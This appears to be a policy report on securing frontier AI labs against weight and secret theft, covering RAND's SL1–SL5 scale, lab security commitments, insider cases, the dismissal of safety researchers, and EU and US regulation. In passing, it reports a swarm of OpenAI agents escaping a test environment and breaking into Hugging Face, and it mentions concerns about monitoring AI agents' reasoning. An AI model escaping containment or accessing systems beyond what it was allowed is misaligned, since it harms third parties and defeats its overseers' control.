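Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier labs and from government. The researchers listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, such as cracking passwords, bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery and seizing a data centre by force. The experts estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, and the researchers worked out what a company would need to stop them. They then set out a scale from SL1 to SL5, with each level matched to a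 class of attacker.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders acting with far fewer resources | Ten | Several months | Up to $1 million |
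| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on a standard operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND defines SL4 as security that can likely stop most standard state operations, but it defines SL5, its highest level, only as security that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority ones.

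SL3 covers insiders such as a disgruntled researcher acting alone. A lab at SL3 could still miss an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service, because the service might give him training, equipment and help from its hackers.

At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The company also has two independent layers of security, so one failure doesn't expose the weights. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight.

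SL4 also requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights, since an intruder might switch off a limit set in software. The company must use confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. It must also vet its investors and occasionally test its employees' integrity. At SL5, the company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers. Nobody may go near the machines unsupervised, and the company makes its own software and hardware or buys them only from extremely reliable suppliers.

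A model that serves customers is harder to protect because they reach it over the internet. RAND did not think ordinary products and practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It recommended developing special devices that would run a model without letting the weights out. A lab could isolate an unreleased model sooner, but its researchers would find the model harder to use.

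All of this rests on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought this limit unnecessary or impractical. Public cases can't settle these disagreements, since many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

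### A separate scale for methods

RAND's 2024 scale measures only the protection of model weights, so employees count only as a possible route to the weights. RAND chose weights partly because they are easier to protect than knowledge of how a model works. Many researchers and engineers need that knowledge, but few people need to read the weights in full.

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets. It has the same five classes of attacker but adds measures for documents, conversations and people. A lab could be at level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. The researchers consulted 20 experts, who were most worried about intelligence gathered from people, including what employees let slip in conversation or at a conference. The experts also thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former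 employees.

### Has anyone come closer to SL5 since 2024?

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the group's first draft standard and focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

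Under the draft, a lab would develop and train its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The systems that use the weights directly would sit in smaller enclaves within that network, each in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data could leave. Anyone who needed to move more would have to carry it on an encrypted disk. These rules would be a serious problem for companies that spread a training run over several data centres, because the sites have to keep exchanging data. The task force admits that such training might become impossible.

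Chips are another obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the computer around them. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, some of this protection still depends on the computer's main processor, and chip makers don't claim to protect against an attacker who can physically handle the hardware. New features take years to develop, so a lab that first asks for them in 2028 probably won't have them by 2029.

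The draft also sets five levels of staff vetting. Only people at the highest level could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and they would have to work in pairs. The task force calls this the strongest version of a government clearance that private companies can manage, but doesn't know whether it would be enough. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that security level.

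OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind all contributed to the draft, so people responsible for security at the labs know what SL5 would involve. Their contributions don't imply that they endorse all of it or that their companies have adopted it.

### Which attackers do the labs plan for?

Anthropic has been the most explicit about which attackers its security is not meant to stop. In May 2025, the company began applying a security standard called ASL-3 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing the dangers of its models. The standard was meant to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees, but against states only when they used broad, untargeted methods.

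That same month, Anthropic had narrowed the standard. The previous version excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, according to Anthropic's (2026) record of the policy's changes. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state, so Anthropic did not promise to stop an engineer whom a foreign service had bribed or threatened.

Otherwise, the measures Anthropic planned for ASL-3 resemble RAND's SL3. In 2024 it said it would give staff only temporary access to weights, require several people to approve sensitive access, plant fake weights to catch intruders and hire outsiders to simulate attacks by insiders. These plans were not binding, though Anthropic said many of the measures were already in place.

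In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, having never fully defined the stricter standards above ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) explained that a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, and quoted RAND's view that SL5 was "currently not possible". It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own security goals are public but not binding. One was to start "moonshot" research into unusually strong security, which had started by April. Another is to keep central records of its important development work and use AI to search them for signs of dangerous insiders, whether people or AI models.

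Anthropic also promised a risk report every three to six months, which must address any gaps between its security and its recommendations for the industry. Outside experts have to review these reports only in certain circumstances, which did not yet apply to any of its models in February. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request a review. The reports may make weaknesses easier to discuss, but Anthropic would still have to fix them.

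OpenAI makes a broader and vaguer claim. After Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest, it said it had built its security programme to guard against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026). That is an aim, and the company has not published evidence that it could stop a state. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous models, described a "High" security standard in general terms and left a stricter "Critical" one for later. It did not specify which attackers the High standard should stop, so outsiders can't reliably place it on RAND's scale.

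Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers directly to RAND's security levels. In 2025 it recommended protection roughly equal to SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and to SL4, rather than SL5, for a model that could fully automate AI research. These were recommended minimums for the whole field, so they don't show what level Google itself has reached.

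### What do outsiders think the labs have reached?

One commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, rates security at the frontier companies at about SL3, which would not stop a state. This can only be a rough estimate, because outsiders can't check whether a lab has two independent layers of security or how many people can reach the weights. They can compare the lab's announcements and known incidents with RAND's lists.

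An SL3 rating may have been too generous until recently. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. From SL2 upwards, RAND requires companies to keep weights only on servers, so a lab that kept them on laptops would not have met even SL2. The speaker expected the practice to decline, and the labs may have ended it since.

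The known incidents are consistent with SL3 for weights, since no one has confirmed a theft of weights in the cases at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. They suggest a lower level for methods. SL3 is supposed to stop thieves like Linwei Ding, who had no known help from an intelligence service, yet Google took 19 months to find his first upload. But he began copying files in 2022, and Google may have improved its security a good deal since then.

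### Years of warnings at OpenAI

The most detailed public criticism of a lab's security has come from people with inside knowledge of OpenAI. Five of them told Reuters, in an article that NDTV republished, that some employees had raised concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Employees told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about OpenAI's technology relatively easily. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

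In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Later that year, after someone broke into OpenAI's messaging system, he shared the memo with some board members. The break-in supported his view that an outsider could get technical information, but it didn't show that China had done so.

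OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Silicon could not establish what he was accused of leaking. He had written the memo the year before, so resentment over his dismissal can't have been his motive for writing it.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, blames competition for inadequate security. He wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries. This is plausible, because a lab may lose customers immediately if it delays a model by a month, but may never find out about a theft.

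Another complaint gives DePue's claim some support. Three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which researchers stress-test new models. Employees often modified the tools, and nobody consistently tested the changes for security problems. Such reviews are ordinary work that needs no new technology, and OpenAI could afford them. If it neglected them, it was probably because other work seemed more urgent.

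Although worried employees are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to reporters, Reuters' sources described specific weaknesses. In July 2026, Hacktron's researchers showed that outsiders could reach the shared code that had worried those sources.

### What does OpenAI say in reply?

OpenAI says that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, that it invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions show its security programme "doing its job". Its best example is finding the recorder in the conference room. OpenAI says the device's maker designed it to evade detection. After finding it, the company gradually limited Alfozan's access and coordinated his dismissal with the FBI to avoid disrupting the investigation.

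This is good evidence that OpenAI searches its rooms and can handle a suspect carefully. It is weaker evidence that the searches are frequent enough, given the weeks of recordings that prosecutors describe. It also doesn't show how well the team would do against a state, because a foreign intelligence service could supply better equipment and tell its agent when to remove it.

OpenAI also says it now conducts regular security reviews of its internal tools. Thorough reviews would answer the earlier complaint, but the company has not published the results. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It isn't clear whether the regular reviews had started by then, so the escape could mean that they were inadequate or came too late.

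The largest reported change came in August 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to its security infrastructure, one person told Reuters. If that is right, DePue was wrong to say that AI leaders can't give up speed for security. But the move came a month after the Hacktron and Hugging Face incidents, so it may only show that OpenAI gives up speed once the danger is obvious.

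OpenAI has not said how many engineers moved or for how long. After Reuters asked for comment, the company announced it was planning its "next internal security sprint". A sprint can fix many known flaws but can't provide the isolated buildings, redesigned chips and vetted staff that the highest security levels require.

### How much would better security slow research?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two levels of protection for algorithmic secrets to impose little burden. Researchers begin to notice the restrictions at level 3, where they can't use their own devices or removable drives for work. At level 4, a company restricts international travel, allows remote work only from approved fixed locations, requires staff to report relationships and bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. At level 5, no one works remotely on the protected secrets, and researchers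 may have to live on site.

Such rules would change the jobs of field staff the most. A forward deployed engineer couldn't take level 5 secrets to a customer's office, so her company would have to keep her from learning them. She might then be less able to explain what the company's next model could do. The rules would also make research harder, because AI research often combines ideas from several areas, and nobody could work in more than one of the most secret compartments.

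Suppose a lab is six months ahead of a rival, and new security rules slow its research by 10 per cent. After a year, the rules have shortened its lead by 1.2 months. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the rules are worthwhile only if they reduce the chance of a theft that year by at least 1.2/6, or 20 percentage points. If the lead is only two months, they have to reduce that chance by at least 60 points.

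These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the harm that terrorists or others could do with a stolen model, which might be enough to justify the rules. But it helps explain why a lab with a narrow lead might put off strict security even if its leaders take spies seriously. The lab will tend to spend less on security than would be best for everyone, because it bears all the losses from the delay but other people would bear much of the harm from a theft.

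The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the highest levels of security would be very expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the cost. Experts from the intelligence community mostly considered measures such as shielded rooms essential against states, while some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. A lab can review its internal tools or limit who can read about a secret project without settling that disagreement, since those steps cost comparatively little.

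### Could secrecy rules silence critics?

Rules against sharing secrets can also discourage employees from telling outsiders about real dangers. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

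Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face incident. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). He believes OpenAI really dismissed him because he had spent months warning that researchers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

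Balesni says the company told him he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, which he denies. In an open letter on 8 October, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They also denied being the source of an article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

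OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had uncovered a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, according to the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It added that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

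Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can sincerely raise safety concerns and also send an outside group something he had no permission to share, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who criticise it. Outsiders can't tell which happened here without knowing what the researchers shared, with whom, and what permission they had. OpenAI may be right to keep the information secret, but it could give the researchers written reasons and let an independent person examine the evidence.

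The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up even if OpenAI was right to make them. According to Wang, the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. If employees don't know which conversations the company allows, cautious ones may avoid METR altogether. Some may also stop reporting security problems. Losing those reports would hurt OpenAI, whose staff had long been pointing out weaknesses when outsiders broke in.

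A company can tighten its rules and protect critics at the same time. At level 2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend both protecting whistleblowers and sharing sensitive research only with people who need it. In March 2026 Anthropic published a policy against retaliation that gives employees more ways to report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy and lets them ask informally whether something might be a breach. Internal channels are less useful when the complaint is about the people who run them. Korbak says that talking to METR, an outside group, was his job, but that didn't settle what he was allowed to tell it. A lab could also agree in writing beforehand what each researcher may share with such groups.

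## What do governments require of AI companies, and what help do they give?

The European Union requires developers of the most powerful AI models to protect those models against theft. California makes the largest developers publish their security practices and follow them, and New York will do much the same from January 2027. The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary commitments and offers of help. Very little of this deals with employees who work outside the office.

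### What can a government do that a company can't?

AI companies can do a lot to protect themselves. Constantin reported that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need prior approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work that year, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024 (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA).

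People like these know how spies work, but hiring them doesn't give a lab access to the government's current intelligence. If the NSA intercepted a message in which a foreign officer discussed one of the lab's researchers, the lab would probably find out only if an agency chose to tell it.

A company also has no power to search an employee's home or demand records from his bank. The hundreds of audio files that prosecutors describe in the Alfozan case were on his personal computer, which OpenAI had no right to seize. The FBI could have used legal orders to get internet providers' records on the 2023 intruder, but OpenAI didn't report the break-in to the bureau.

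Background checks have a similar limit. A private firm can confirm an applicant's degrees and look for court cases, but it can't compare her name with visa files or intelligence reports. A government can make that comparison, though its records may be wrong or out of date.

Government help may still not be enough. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

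### What might the help cost?

A company that depends on the government for protection may find it harder to refuse the government's other demands. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*, President Trump then ordered agencies to cut ties with the company, and the defence secretary named it a "supply chain risk", a label normally associated with foreign threats. Anthropic has filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation.

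The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, turned this approach into a general policy. It directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including that no company should be able to disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology.

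Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year at a time, including for sharing intelligence about threats. A lab that quarrelled with the Pentagon might therefore need an exception to keep receiving some warnings about spies. It might not, because the memorandum separately offers security partnerships to "willing" companies and doesn't exclude those that have lost contracts.

Working with investigators can also delay a company's response. The FBI may want a suspect to continue so it can gather evidence, while the company wants to lock him out. Nine days passed between OpenAI's discovery of the recorder and Alfozan's arrest, which would be far too long to wait if a suspect had access to the model weights.

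Officials have conflicts of interest too. An intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in widely used software may prefer to keep it secret and use it against foreign targets, which leaves American companies exposed to anyone else who finds it. The government also buys the labs' models while deciding how to oversee them. Labs therefore have reason to keep their own security teams and seek independent advice, but little reason to ignore a warning that a particular employee is in danger.

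### What does European law require?

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. A model has systemic risk if it is powerful enough to cause serious harm on a large scale, and the law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations.

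The Act doesn't define "adequate". The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives more detail. The Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't have to show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

Each signatory of the Code must set a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. OpenAI says it guards against nation-states, so it would struggle to claim that it doesn't expect them. But unlike RAND's SL5, the Code doesn't require a signatory to withstand a state's top-priority operation.

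The Code also lists measures against insiders. Signatories run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who might reasonably gain that access. They train staff to recognise insider threats, restrict entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and inspect those sites for unauthorised people and devices. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. The measures concentrate on weights, so they do less to protect algorithmic secrets.

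A signatory generally has five days after learning that its model weights have been stolen to send a first report to the European Commission's AI Office. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), a German news agency report, gives the maximum fine for inadequate precautions as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million.

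### What did the Commission ask in August 2026?

The AI Office used its new powers within weeks. It sent one set of requests about safety and security, and another about copyright and training data to more than 30 companies. In the first set, it asked how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, and how they monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. "Human" risks presumably include dishonest employees, but the summary doesn't mention spies or travel.

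Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date is more likely for a formal letter because the 29th was a Saturday. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but in October its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told European news agencies that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

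The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission require documents from providers of general-purpose models. Each request must warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't sufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. Answering a simple request is optional under a separate part of the Act, which covers AI systems.

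Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the EU asked AI developers to detail their security practices a few weeks after several labs' AI systems had been involved in cybersecurity incidents, so espionage was probably not the immediate concern. Even so, a lab that has to describe its controls on people and buildings may find gaps that a spy could use.

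### What do American states require?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum standard for that security, so a company with modest security can comply by describing it honestly. The company can also leave out details that would reveal trade secrets or weaken its defences.

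Under California's SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so SB 53 wouldn't normally require a report if a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it to train its own. The European Code would require one, because it treats the theft itself as serious.

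New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

| Law | Who must comply | From when | Who checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | The AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
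| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

Illinois SB 315 requires audits starting in 2028, while SB 53 doesn't require any. An auditor who examined access records could find, for example, that 400 people can open files that a lab's framework reserves for 40. The audits will help against spies only if they cover this kind of security as well as model testing.

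### What have the labs promised Washington?

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that sets up a voluntary framework for releasing frontier models securely. The policy behind it includes protecting American intellectual property from theft, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order asks companies to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. These tests can measure a model's capabilities, but not how easily someone could steal it.

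The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside assessor, and a board committee to oversee them all. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no regulatory requirements.

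Under the US AI accord, companies' own models must "not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the subject as unauthorised access to technical systems, which could suggest protection against hackers. The accord doesn't require a test of whether a spy could get in, though an outside assessor might notice weak security while checking the controls on models. Each company can choose its assessor, and the accord doesn't specify a testing method.

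### What is the Super Intelligence Force doing?

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). MeriTalk (2026) reported that the force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, which makes them due around 1 February 2027. It doesn't seem to have published any by early December.

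After the force's first meeting, Clayton called both commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" and cited the bugging case at OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable. He did not say a state was behind the bugging. The force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement. A separate council of scientific advisers will study the risks.

Clayton has said the force is considering mandatory incident reports. He gave the example of Anthropic's AI agents submitting 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. A rule written for cases like that might not cover a stolen laptop. According to MeriTalk, Scott Kupor, the force's vice chair, has discussed independent security audits. The results would go to company boards, and officials could verify compliance. These audits would do more against espionage if they also covered how companies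 protect their secrets.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November, with representatives from the FBI and the department's National Security Division. It will coordinate cases and recommend enforcement priorities, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. One of its aims is to prevent foreign states from misusing AI. The task force could make prosecutions of spies more consistent, but it gives the labs no new security duties.

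### What help is on offer?

NSPM-11 contains the broadest American offer of help. It gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with companies that want help securing their most advanced technology. The officials may share intelligence about threats, help to vet staff, improve the security of data centres and support research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone". That research could include work on the special hardware that RAND thinks labs need to defend against the strongest states. The memorandum doesn't promise help to any particular company or require agencies to announce which companies take part.

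It also mentions joint "red-team" exercises, in which friendly experts play the attacker. In AI, this often means trying to make a model misbehave. A lab worried about spies would benefit more from having government specialists try to steal a file or persuade an employee to reveal a password.

The memorandum suggests giving AI companies technical support like that given to defence contractors. The NSA offers those contractors free services, including a filter that blocks connections to known malicious internet addresses. Such a filter could stop a deceptive link from opening on a travelling engineer's laptop, but only if the laptop used the filter outside the office and the NSA already knew the address was malicious.

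The FBI investigates foreign spying and also briefs companies on it. A briefing is most useful when it includes something a company couldn't find out for itself, such as a false name that a recruiter has used elsewhere. The bureau can't always share such details, because that might expose a source. It can tell more to a lab that has a few security staff with clearances, but those staff may not be allowed to tell an employee why they are worried about her.

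Britain and its allies offer more general advice. In October 2024 the security services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand launched *Secure Innovation*, shared guidance for young technology companies. It advises them to make a board member responsible for security, check their investors and partners, and plan for the risks of expanding abroad. Earlier that year the NSA and its allied partners published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, for organisations that run AI systems developed by others. It is useful for customers that host a lab's model, because the lab's forward deployed engineers rely on the customers' defences as well as their own company's.

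### Do any of these measures cover staff outside the office?

Of the legal measures, the European Code comes closest to covering staff who work outside the office, because its background checks depend on what an employee can access, not where she works. The checks apply to a researcher or contractor who can open unreleased weights from home. They probably don't apply to a salesperson in Singapore who has only customer records, or a forward deployed engineer who uses only released models.

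The American state laws don't prescribe travel rules. If a lab promised loaner laptops in its published framework, SB 53 would require it to provide them, which gives labs a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Neither the White House Accord nor the offer of partnerships in NSPM-11 mentions travel or remote work, although warnings about particular spies and help with vetting could protect field staff.

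Security clearance and export rules apply to some field staff, and anyone can use government travel advice. Otherwise, a researcher without a clearance who flies to a conference in Dubai mainly has to follow her employer's rules, and the employer decides how strict they are.
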